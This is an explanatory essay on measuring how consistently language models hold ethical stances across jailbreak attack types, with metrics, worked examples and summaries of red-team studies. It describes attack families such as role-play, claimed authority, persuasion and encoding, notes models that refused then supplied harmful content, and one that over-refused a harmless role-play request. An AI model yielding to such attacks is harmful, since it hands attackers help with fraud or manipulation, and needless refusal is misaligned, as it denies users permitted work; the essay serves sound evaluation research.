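# Consistency of ethical stance across attack types as a measure of alignment robustness

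## Ethical stances, attack types and what consistency means

Consistency of ethical stance across attack types is the degree to which an AI model holds the same position on a moral question when people press it in different ways. Most of the research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. Such a model may refuse to help with a fraud when asked outright, but help when the same request is part of a story or comes from someone who claims to be a police officer. A tester who tried only the plain request would think the model was safe. Researchers disagree about whether equal resistance to every approach shows that a model's good conduct is deeply ingrained, partly because people use the word "consistent" for several different quantities.

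Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a controlled process that model developers typically run themselves. An attack that gets past a model's safety rules is called a jailbreak.

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, describe the aim of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, though they concede that no definition is universally accepted. One of their four objectives for an aligned system is robustness, which they define as resilience across varied situations and under adversarial pressure. They stress that the system must keep its objective as well as its abilities. For example, if a model still does arithmetic well under pressure but abandons its ethical stance, its abilities are robust but its alignment is not.

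### What studies record as a stance

Researchers cannot observe an ethical stance directly, so they record a refusal, a moral verdict or a chosen action instead.

If a user asks for a letter that will trick a pensioner out of her savings and the model declines to write it, the tester records a refusal. The tester must also decide how to count partial answers. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sorted responses to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9% of responses complied fully and 10.9% complied in part, so counting partial answers as failures makes the failure rate almost three times as high as counting only full compliance.

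A moral verdict is a judgement about somebody's conduct, such as who was at fault in a quarrel between flatmates. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 accounts of quarrels from a Reddit forum. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. Such cases have no agreed right answer, so the researchers counted changes of verdict rather than errors.

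*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) gives an example of ethical stance as a chosen action. A poor family needs medicine for a sick child and cannot pay, while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. The model must pick one of four options, which Singh's group had already rated for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness. Google's Gemma-2-27B, without extra moral training, served the wealthy customer when an attacker cast it as a scheming fictional character.

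What counts as giving up a stance differs for refusals, verdicts and actions. A refusal can fail only by turning into compliance. A verdict can flip either way, and some flips may be improvements. An action can get slightly worse without anyone calling it a failure. None of the three records shows that the original stance was right, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that became more consistent without judging any better.

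### Kinds of pressure, and why subject matter is separate

An attack type is a class of attempts that work by the same kind of pressure. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, merged earlier lists into seven families:

- Impersonation and fiction: the attacker gives the model a role, or sets the request in a story, so that its usual limits seem not to apply.
- Privilege escalation: the attacker claims administrative standing, or claims that the model is running without restrictions.
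- Persuasion: the attacker argues, cites experts, appeals to feelings, insists, hurries or threatens.
- Cognitive overload: the attacker surrounds the request with so much complexity that the model loses track of its safety constraints.
- Encoding and obfuscation: the attacker disguises the surface of the request, for instance through odd spelling or a different script.
- Goal conflict: the attacker sets the model a second aim that competes with its safety rules.
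- Data poisoning: the attacker corrupts the conversation itself, with false premises, bad examples or slow escalation. (Elsewhere the phrase usually means tampering with training data.)

Some familiar kinds of pressure can fall under more than one attack type. An appeal to authority counts as persuasion if it cites an expert, but as privilege escalation if the attacker claims to be the system's administrator. Repeated pressure counts as persuasion if the attacker only insists, and as data poisoning if each step goes further than the last.

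Other researchers classify attacks differently. SORRY-Bench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has twenty attack types in four groups, which *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) lists as writing style, other languages, encoding and persuasion. Singh used five types: pragmatic argument, credentials, fiction, moral inversion and a direct order to set ethics aside. The choice of list affects the average result across attack types. If a list has six kinds of disguise and one kind of persuasion, the average mostly measures resistance to disguise.

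Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and collected 1,364 conversations. Of the seven families, data poisoning had the highest success rate, at 17.2%, and encoding had the lowest, at 9.4%. Plain requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. These figures do not isolate the families very well, because the students chose their own techniques and most conversations combined several, so one conversation can count towards more than one family.

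Harm category, meaning the subject of a request, such as fraud, violence or privacy, is a separate axis from attack type, and even scores on one axis don't imply even scores on the other. A request for a stranger's home address belongs to privacy whether the attacker argues for it or hides it in a cipher. Lin and colleagues cover harms in a separate chapter, and the most detailed scheme they describe has 61 specific types. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) reports scores on both axes. Across attacks, the success score of a model built on Granite, an 8-billion-parameter base model, ranged from 0.010 under a simple cipher to 0.111 under pressure not to refuse. Across subjects, one model's scores ranged from 0.018 for violence to 0.085 for sexual content.

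### Other things that go by the name of consistency

A model can also be consistent across paraphrases, repeated samples and harm categories. All three are easy to mistake for consistency across attack types.

Paraphrase consistency is the share of reworded pairs on which the model gives the same answer. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found values between 0.90 and 1.00 for five recent models, though with only ten pairs, a single flip lowers a model's score by 0.10. A high score does not show that a model's verdicts will survive larger changes. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial edits to their quarrels, 7.5% of verdicts flipped, compared with 24.3% when they retold the same events from another point of view. Neither change involved any attempt to persuade the model. In 37.9% of the quarrels, the verdict withstood the trivial edits but flipped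 when the point of view changed.

Repeated samples matter because language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small models twenty times, varying only the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests drew at least two different kinds of response. For each request, he computed a stability index, the share of the twenty responses that fell into the most common category. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models gave inconsistent judgments on 4% to 13% of quarrels even when the text was unchanged, which accounts for most of the effect of their trivial edits. If a model is tested once with each attack and refuses under persuasion but complies under role-play, chance alone could explain the difference.

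Larsen's index also varied with the subject. It averaged 0.990 for requests about self-harm (only 15 of them) and 0.568 for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A figure pooled over all subjects can therefore depend a good deal on how many copyright requests the test set contains.

### The measures

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives up its stance. Researchers call the person, model or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded the judge. Lin and colleagues note that some studies search the response for apologetic phrases, while others ask a second language model. The choice can greatly affect the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated unchanged requests and had an apparent success rate of 100% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model assessed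 the answers. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a success only if at least four of five judges find the response harmful. Under that rule, single-message persuasion succeeded 7.63% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 0.42% of the time against Fable 5. A model that refuses everything also scores zero, so careful testers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as well.

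Suppose a tester puts $N$ requests to a model under each of $K$ attack types. Let $f_{ik}$ be 1 if the model gives up its stance on request $i$ under attack type $k$, and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate for type $k$ is

$$\text{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{ik}$$

and the gap between attack types is the distance from the most effective type to the least effective:

$$\text{gap} = \max_k \text{ASR}_k - \min_k \text{ASR}_k$$

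Degradation compares the model with itself under no attack. Let $s_k$ be its score under attack type $k$ and $s_0$ its score with no attack, where higher means worse. Then

$$\text{mean degradation} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k - s_0) \qquad \text{worst-case degradation} = \max_k\,(s_k - s_0)$$

Singh's results show how much mean and worst-case degradation can differ. On his 30 scenarios, the untrained Gemma-2-27B scored 0.048 with no attack and between 0.145 and 0.265 under the five attacks, a mean degradation of 0.162 and a worst-case degradation of 0.217. After training that rewarded moral reasoning, the mean degradation was 0.031 and the worst case was 0.093. Fiction was the worst case both before and after training. Training cut the mean to about a fifth of its earlier value and the worst case to somewhat under half, but Singh warns against relying on such ratios because they divide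 small numbers.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* includes the condition with no attack in its "mean success rate", so it is not an average over the attacks alone. For its Llama-based model, the score was highest with no attack, at 0.098. The four attacks alone average 0.038, so the mean degradation is negative.

Two further measures follow individual requests across attack types. Item-level consistency is the share of requests on which the stance is the same under every type:

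$$\text{item-level consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\,i : f_{i1} = f_{i2} = \dots = f_{iK}\,\}\bigr|$$

(With more than two possible verdicts, one compares the verdicts themselves.) The union failure rate is the share of requests on which at least one attack type succeeds:

$$\text{union failure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\,i : f_{ik} = 1 \text{ for at least one } k\,\}\bigr|$$

To calculate either figure, the tester has to give the model the same requests under every attack and record the result for each request under each attack, because a table of success rates by attack type doesn't contain enough information.

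### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models each face ten requests under three attack types. Both refuse all ten when nobody attacks, and both fail two requests under each type. Model A always fails the same two, while Model B fails a different two each time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests failed under persuasion | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Requests failed under role-play | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
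| Requests failed under claimed authority | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| Average attack success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Gap between attack types | 0 | 0 |
| Union failure rate | 20% | 60% |
| Item-level consistency | 100% | 40% |

Mean and worst-case degradation are also the same for both models, at 20 percentage points. But an attacker who tries all three approaches gets model A to comply with two of the ten requests and model B with six. Averages, gaps, worst cases and composite scores built from them do not show this difference.

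Item-level consistency can also mislead, since a model that gave in to every attack on every request would score 100%. For refusals, item-level consistency equals one minus the union failure rate, plus the share of requests on which every attack succeeds. This gives 1 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1 for model A and 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4 for model B.

The union failure rate is at least the highest single success rate and at most the sum of them all. Models A and B are at the two ends of that range, and real models seem to fall in between. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), which calls the union failure rate "Union Coverage", tested a small open model, Mistral-7B, on 100 harmful requests with an automated attack that could use role-play, logical appeal or claimed authority. After one round, the three approaches had succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests.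 The union was 48%, within a possible range of 24% to 60% and closer to model B's end than to model A's. After three rounds, the best single approach had reached 69% and the union 88%.

The discrepancy can be larger with more attacks. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports on eleven attacks against models that read both images and text. The union failure rate was 3.3 times the average success rate when the model had no defence, and up to 6.8 times under one of the defences.

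Some of this excess probably comes from making three attempts rather than from varying the attacks, since Larsen's results show that a second or third attempt can succeed by luck. To measure what variety contributes, a tester would have to run a single approach three times and compare the union of those runs with the union of three different approaches.

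## The case for consistency as a sign of robust alignment

A model may pass a test against one attack type because it was trained on that type. If a developer trains a model to refuse role-play attacks and then tests it with more role-play, the developer learns very little from a pass about what the model will do when a user argues with it, claims to be a doctor or writes the request in code. If the model also holds its stance against those attacks, the developer may have fixed each weakness separately, but a simpler explanation is that the model responds to the harm in the request, whatever form the request takes. Such a model should also resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which developers can't test for directly.

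The case for using consistency as a measure is that a model with a general ethical disposition is likely to resist different types of attack about equally well, while a model with a patchwork of separate fixes is less likely to. The argument applies to moral verdicts and chosen actions as well as refusals. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) and *ERTS* (Chaudhari, 2026) both apply several kinds of pressure to moral scenarios. Researchers have also looked for a shared disposition inside models, but this argument needs only evidence from the models' behaviour.

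### Two causes of uneven failure

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attack exploits competing objectives when it sets these aims against each other, so that the model can refuse only by doing something else its training discouraged. To check that the conflict mattered, Wei and colleagues removed it from two such attacks while keeping their form. Against OpenAI's GPT-4, the success rate fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other. They tested only 32 requests, so the drop from 22% to 6% is a difference of only five requests.

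Mismatched generalisation happens because a model learns its abilities from a huge, varied body of text but learns safe behaviour from a much narrower set of examples. It may learn to read a text encoding without training on any encoded requests that it should refuse. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests when they were written in one simple encoding. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, apparently because it could not read them, and 91% of its responses were too unclear to classify.

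Both causes should make failure uneven, because attacks differ in how much they put a model's aims in conflict and in how closely they resemble the safety examples. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 did fail unevenly. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model complied with.

| Kind of pressure | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Role-play (the most effective of four attacks) | 75% | 9% |
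| A simple encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Overload with unrelated requests | 44% | 47% |
| Several techniques combined (the most effective of three attacks) | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

A tester who tried only role-play would have thought Claude v1.3 far safer than GPT-4. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. (They write that every role-play attack on Claude had a 0% success rate, but their results show one at 9%.) Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside one of these role-plays, which suggests that it was reacting to the role-play rather than to what the user wanted. It resisted one attack type almost completely but had a union failure rate of 100%, as one would expect from a patchwork.

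These models are now several generations old. The researchers also had no access to the companies' training data, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a leading hypothesis and says that researchers do not understand the failures well. If the hypothesis is roughly right, consistent resistance across attack types is some evidence that a model has neither weakness, because either one would probably show up under at least one type of attack.

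### What image classifiers showed

Researchers had earlier found the same problem in image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. An attacker alters the picture so that a person still recognises the object but the program misidentifies it. The usual defence is to train the program on altered pictures.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, asked whether this defence works against alterations that were absent from training. On their scale, a score of 100 roughly matches the best accuracy achievable by training directly against the attack being tested. Their main example was an attack that may change every pixel by up to a fixed limit. As they raised the limit used in training from 4 to 32, the score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Over the same range, the average score on six unseen attacks, which included warping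 and artificial fog and snow, fell from 42.3 to 31.8, a decline that testing only the trained attack would have missed.

Some resistance did carry over, since 31.8 was more than twice the average of 14.0 that a classifier with no defence scored on the six unseen attacks. Training against a different attack, one that limits the total change to the picture, raised the average to 50.7. Training against both attacks at once took twice the computing power and reached only 50.9. A companion paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), found that training against strong warping generally improved accuracy on strongly warped images and reduced it against every other attack type.

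A year later, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, got better results by training against a much broader target, an approximation of every change too small for a person to notice. They then tested five attack types not used in training, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier identified it correctly under all five. Their classifier's accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 0.5% and 12.3% for classifiers trained on the two narrower attacks that Kang's group had used. So training can produce resistance that extends well beyond the attacks in the training set. That resistance was still far from complete, and the strongest attack they devised cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

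Worst-case robustness has remained poor. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested sixteen defended classifiers against nine attack types at twenty strengths each. Average robustness had improved over the years, but every classifier did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. *Position* (2024) reports 3.30% robustness for the best approach on its worst attack. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) found that classifiers trained on some disguises resisted those well but did not necessarily resist even similar new ones. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks as the field's most important open gap, although it relies largely on Dai and colleagues' results.

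This finding may not carry over to ethical stances. A fooled classifier makes a mistake, but a jailbroken language model, as Wei and colleagues point out, uses an ability that its developers wanted it to withhold. The classifier results do show that training can produce excellent scores on one attack type with little general resistance to attack. Whether the same is true of language models has to be tested on language models.

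### Defences for language models

Some defences for language models protect mainly against the types of attack included in their training. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes tests of AlphaSteer, a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to make it refuse attacks. The researchers applied it to a small Mistral model and added attack families to its training in stages. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with lower meaning safer. With one family in training, that family scored 8.8 and the other five averaged 32.3. With three in training, the remaining three still averaged 29.6. One family scored 38.5, 37.5 and 35.7 in the stages before it was added to training, and 7.8 once it was included.

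When all six attack families were in training, every score lay between 1.8 and 8.2, so the model resisted all six about equally well. The earlier stages show why it would have been a mistake to infer a general disposition from the final scores alone.

Other defences seem to generalise. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a model to work out what a user really wants before answering. The researchers removed coded language, role-play and unusual formatting from the training set, which together had made up about a fifth of the attack examples. The model still resisted these three kinds of attack better than two rival defences did. The researchers explain that every jailbreak hides a harmful intent, so a model that looks for the intent does not need to recognise the particular trick. This is close to a general disposition, though it is less clear how it applies to a user who hides nothing and simply insists.

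*AttentionSwitch* (2026) defends a model by adjusting selected internal components. When trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the training also included two families of jailbreak. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases, so the defence did not succeed simply by refusing more. But the developers ran these tests themselves, and even with an average of 96.4%, the defence could be weak against one attack type.

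*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) teaches a model to draft an answer privately and check it for harm before replying. A version trained on a single collection of jailbreaks did better across several attack methods than a model given ordinary training on the same source. Adding more varied attacks to the training improved resistance to methods that were still absent from it. Varied training can therefore build general resistance as well as defenses against specific attacks, and knowing that a developer trained against many attack types does not show which of these happened.

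### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how strongly a set of passes supports a general disposition over a patchwork. Suppose the two are equally likely before testing. A model passes an attack type if its attack success rate stays below a limit the tester fixed in advance. Suppose also that a model with a general disposition passes each type with probability 0.95, and a patchwork passes each with probability 0.70.

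A single pass is $0.95/0.70 \approx 1.36$ times as likely from a general disposition as from a patchwork. If the five results are independent once we know which kind of model we have, we can multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{disposition}\mid 5\text{ passes})}{P(\text{patchwork}\mid 5\text{ passes})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{5} \approx 4.6$$

Odds of 4.6 to 1 are a probability of about 0.82. If the five types are effectively the same attack, the five results count as only one, and the probability is only about 0.58. The right-hand column of the table gives the chance that the model will pass a sixth, independent attack type that is untried on it.

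| Result (invented numbers) | Probability of a general disposition | Chance of passing a sixth type |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Five passes, one underlying mechanism | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Five passes, two underlying mechanisms | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Five passes, all independent | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Four passes and one failure, all independent | 0.36 | 0.79 |

A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. A general disposition fails an attack type with probability 0.05 and a patchwork with probability 0.30, so one failure divides the odds in favor of a general disposition by six, and it takes almost six further passes to restore them. A consistency score that averages over attack types would give that failure too little weight.

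The result also depends on how good the patchwork is. If a patchwork passes each type with probability 0.85, five independent passes bring the probability of a general disposition to only 0.64. As developers patch more of the known attacks, the same set of passes becomes weaker evidence.

### Testing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the attack types differ in mechanism. A sceptic could use Wei's account to argue that if every jailbreak exploits either competing objectives or mismatched generalisation, seven attack types provide at most two independent tests, and the answer is nearer 0.65 than 0.82. Based on the 2023 results, I think this objection goes too far, because a single cause can leave many separate gaps.

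Claude v1.3 complied with 38% of requests disguised in one encoding, but with none when the attacker disguised them by swapping letters for similar-looking symbols. GPT-4 and Claude did about equally badly on the encoding but very differently on role-play, so a model's result on one attack type doesn't reliably predict its result on the other. A tester can use such comparisons to count distinct mechanisms. If every model that passes one attack type also passes another, the two types should probably count as one.

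The calculation also gives a patchwork the same 0.70 chance of passing each attack type, which is wrong if the developer trained against the types in the test. A patchwork would then pass about as often as a general disposition, and five passes would barely change the odds. AlphaSteer's final scores are an example. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping some attack types out of training, which is why Kang and colleagues advised them not to train on the six attacks in their test. Outside testers often cannot find out what a company trained on, so they may have to invent new attack types. Passes on those deserve more weight than passes on well-known ones.

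Each attack must be tested with the same requests, because a difference between subjects, such as the one Larsen found between self-harm and copyright, can be mistaken for a difference between attack types. Even then, an attack can change what the user is asking for. A model that writes a scene in which a forger boasts about his work, for example, has not necessarily given up its stance against providing instructions for forgery. Wei and colleagues handled both problems by using the same 32 requests with every attack and counting a success only when the response addressed the original request.

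The category for unclear responses matters too. When GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to read an encoded request, it produced nothing harmful, but only because it did not understand the request. A tester who counts such cases as passes will overrate weak models, which may lose their apparent consistency as they become more capable. The tester can check for this by sending a harmless request in the same disguise. If the model cannot answer that either, the original result is not evidence about its ethical stance. A harmless control also identifies a model that refuses anything resembling an attack, as Claude did with role-play.

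Outside filters are harder to deal with. A filter is a separate program that checks requests to the model or its answers, and developers often combine one with safety training. A filter on answers could produce almost perfect consistency. Instructions for making a poison look much the same whether the user got them by argument or by role-play, so the filter would block them in both cases, even though the model had given up its stance in both. Suppose that a general disposition, a patchwork and a patchwork behind a good filter are equally likely initially, and that the filtered model passes each type with probability 0.95. Five independent passes then raise the probability of a general disposition from 0.33 to only 0.45, and raise the probability of a filtered patchwork by the same amount.

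One reply is that a weak filter would make resistance inconsistent. Wei and colleagues note that a filter that cannot decode a message cannot flag its contents, so a model that depends on such a filter should resist plain persuasion but fail against disguised requests. Equal resistance to both is therefore evidence against reliance on a weak filter. A strong filter could still produce that result, and Wei and colleagues recommend safeguards as sophisticated as the model itself. The more closely developers follow that advice, the less an outsider can learn about the model from the behaviour of the whole product.

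The better reply is to test the model with its filters switched off. Developers can do this for their own systems, and anyone can do it for a model whose weights are public. Someone with access only to a commercial chatbot usually cannot, and should treat consistent refusals as evidence about the product. That may be all a customer needs to know, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without the filter.

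## The case for judging a model by its weakest point

Security engineers start by considering what an attacker would do. Someone who wants help with a fraud tries a story if arguing fails, and if the story works, he tells others, who then skip the arguing. On this view, a model is only as safe as it is against the most effective attack, and its success against the others matters little. Whether a single disposition lies behind the refusals also matters less, because the attacker gets the same help either way.

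### Averages and worst cases

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives an early formal statement of this view for image classifiers. It defines two error rates for a classifier that faces several attack types. The first is an average over the attack types. The second, labelled "max", lets the attacker choose the most effective type for each image. It is therefore the union failure rate, meaning the share of images on which at least one attack type succeeds, rather than the success rate of the single most effective type.

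Tramèr and Boneh used average accuracy across attacks to study whether resistance to one attack reduces resistance to another. For security, they considered it more natural to measure accuracy against the union of attacks, where the attacker can choose any of them. They trained one classifier of handwritten digits to resist small changes to the pixels. It got 91.4% of digits right under that attack and almost none when the attacker rotated or shifted the picture. Its average accuracy across the two attacks was 45.8%, but an attacker who could choose between them would reduce its accuracy to 0.2%.

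Training against both attacks raised average accuracy to 87.6% and accuracy against an attacker who chooses between them to 83.8%. Because such pairs of figures were close, Tramèr and Boneh inferred that most pictures withstood either every attack or none, like the requests to model A in the earlier example. Language models may not follow this pattern as closely, since the small Mistral model that Maple and colleagues tested behaved more like model B.

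Even the union can overstate robustness, because an attacker can combine attacks. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed a weaker pixel attack with a smaller rotation, the accuracy of the same digit classifier fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

An average can be the right measure when a defender knows how often each attack will occur, because the defender can then weight the error rates by those frequencies, as Dai and colleagues point out. A school whose pupils mostly try role-play on a homework helper might reasonably do this. But a plain average weights all attack types as if they were equally common, and even carefully chosen weights go out of date when attackers learn which type works and use it more often.

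### Three models from one company

The strict judging rule discussed earlier comes from a 2026 red-team study of Anthropic's models by researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. They tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten subject categories, using four types of automated attack. Two were adaptive searches, in which another model keeps revising its approach based on the target's replies. The third was one-shot persuasion, a single message that argues for compliance. The fourth disguised the requests in fixed ways, regardless of how the target responded.

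The researchers did not complete one of the two searches, and the table leaves it out. The first four rows give the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the next two count only attempts that drew a reply.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
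| Search and persuasion pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Gap between search and persuasion, all attempts | 5.52 points | 4.60 points | 1.12 points |

An automatic scorer first flagged apparent successes, and five judge models then voted on each one under the four-of-five rule. The judges differed in strictness, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirming 20.0% of the flagged attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 66.5%. The researchers kept every vote, so they could recalculate the pooled rates under looser and stricter rules.

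| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Two of five | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| Three of five | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| Four of five | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the most robust model under every rule. Opus 4.8 was the least robust when one or two judges' votes were enough to count an attack as successful, and Fable 5.1 was the least robust when the rule required three or more. Requiring five votes instead of four removed about three-quarters of the successes against Opus 4.8 but only half of those against Fable 5.1, so the judges found Fable 5.1's failures more clear-cut.

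All five judges had found some of Fable 5.1's responses to persuasion harmful, and the researchers also read a small sample of these. About a fifth of the sample opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the user had asked for. The researchers agreed with the judges that these were failures, but nobody has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale.

### An even profile can be a weak one

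Fable 5.1 has the most even profile of the three models because it has the smallest gap between search and persuasion, but it also has the highest pooled failure rate. Ranking the models by evenness alone would therefore put the least robust one first.

The gap shows how much an attacker gains by knowing which attack works better. An attacker who tosses a coin to choose between search and persuasion can expect the pooled rate. Choosing the better attack instead gives the higher rate, a gain of 2.76 percentage points against Opus 4.8, 2.30 against Fable 5 and 0.56 against Fable 5.1, where the two attacks work about equally well.

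Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the attack success rate rose by 3.73 points for search and by 7.21 points for persuasion. The gap between the two fell from 4.60 points to 1.12 because the defence against persuasion, which had been the stronger one, declined more. A developer who tracked only the gap would have recorded this as progress, although the model had become more vulnerable to both attacks.

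Fable 5.1 may also look the most even of the three models only because nobody tested it against fixed disguises. If it resisted them as well as the other two did, its gap across the three attack types would be about 8.6 points, compared with 8.35 for Opus 4.8 and 4.98 for Fable 5. It would then be the least even model, with no change in its behaviour. Including disguises, with each attack type weighted equally, also lowers the average for Opus 4.8 from 5.76% to 3.90%. Its highest rate stays at 8.52%, because adding an easier test cannot lower a maximum.

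### Why one worst figure is not enough

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 have almost the same worst-case attack success rates, 8.52% and 8.75%. The difference is 18 requests out of 7,826, which could easily be chance. On the same requests, persuasion succeeded 235 times against Opus 4.8 and 597 times against Fable 5.1. Persuasion also takes less effort, since it needs only one message. The worst-case rates therefore don't show that an attacker with little time or skill would find Fable 5.1 a much easier target.

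A high attack success rate can mean that the model is weak or that the attack is strong. Dai and colleagues separate the two by dividing a classifier's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy any classifier achieves under that attack, then taking the lowest ratio. The same calculation works here with Fable 5 as the reference, because it did best of the three models under both attacks. Fable 5.1 resisted 91.25% of searches and 92.37% of persuasion attempts, which are 96% and 93% of Fable 5's rates. Its weakest point relative to its predecessor is therefore persuasion, even though search succeeds more often. For Opus 4.8, the lowest ratio is 96%, under search. The lowest ratio therefore distinguishes Fable 5.1 from Opus 4.8, while their raw worst-case rates do not.

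Tramèr and Boneh would prefer the union failure rate, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. The Italian researchers publish a rate for each attack type but no union rate. For search and persuasion combined, it must lie between 8.52% and 11.52% for Opus 4.8, between 5.02% and 5.44% for Fable 5, and between 8.75% and 16.38% for Fable 5.1. The range is widest for Fable 5.1, whose failure rates are the most even, because the two attacks may have succeeded on largely different requests. Counting the requests that failed under both would give the exact rate.

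The same reasoning applies to harm categories, since a criminal usually wants to commit a particular crime. Across search and persuasion, Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts in the psychological manipulation subcategory, one of 55 in the study. The worst subcategory was phishing and ransomware for Opus 4.8, at 26.7%, and misinformation for Fable 5, at 21.7%. A defender who knows only the pooled rate of 8.19% would badly underestimate the risk from someone who wants to manipulate a victim.

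### Empty replies

Fable 5's low rates are partly due to empty replies. It returned an empty reply to 43.9% of the search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8 and 23.6% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, its advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears under search but remains large under persuasion.

An empty reply is a security success because the attacker gets nothing, but it is weaker evidence of an ethical stance. All 7,826 requests were harmful, so the results cannot show whether Fable 5 also gives empty replies to legitimate questions, such as a nurse asking about a dangerous dose. The rates for answered attempts are also hard to compare, because each model answered a different set. If Fable 5 gave empty replies to the most harmful requests, the ones it answered were milder than those Opus 4.8 answered.

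Without the empty replies, Fable 5 becomes the model that looks least even, with a gap of 9.05 points, compared with 7.06 for Opus 4.8 and 2.57 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is still the most even and still has the highest rate under both attacks.

### How far to trust the comparison

The main weakness of the study is that the models did not all face the same attacker. The researchers used one version of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer version to attack Fable 5.1. A more skilful attacker would make Fable 5.1 look worse than it is.

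The researchers reply that a better attacker should raise the success rates of search and persuasion about equally. They overstate their case by writing that, among answered attempts, the difference between the two Fable models under search is exactly zero, since their own figures show a rise from 9.74% to 12.07%. Persuasion still rose far more, from 0.69% to 9.50%. They also observe that search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 on requests concerning child safety, at 5.49% compared with 10.17%, which a stronger attacker would not explain. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that Fable 5.1 really is easier to persuade, but they do not establish by how much, and the researchers stand by only the direction of the change. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but they have not done so.

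Coverage was uneven too. The second adaptive search reached 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. It succeeded 4.70% of the time against Fable 5. The researchers never ran it against Fable 5.1, which faced only two of the four attack types. The attacking model also did the first round of scoring in its search campaign, and the judges saw only what it had flagged, so all the rates are probably too low, perhaps by different amounts.

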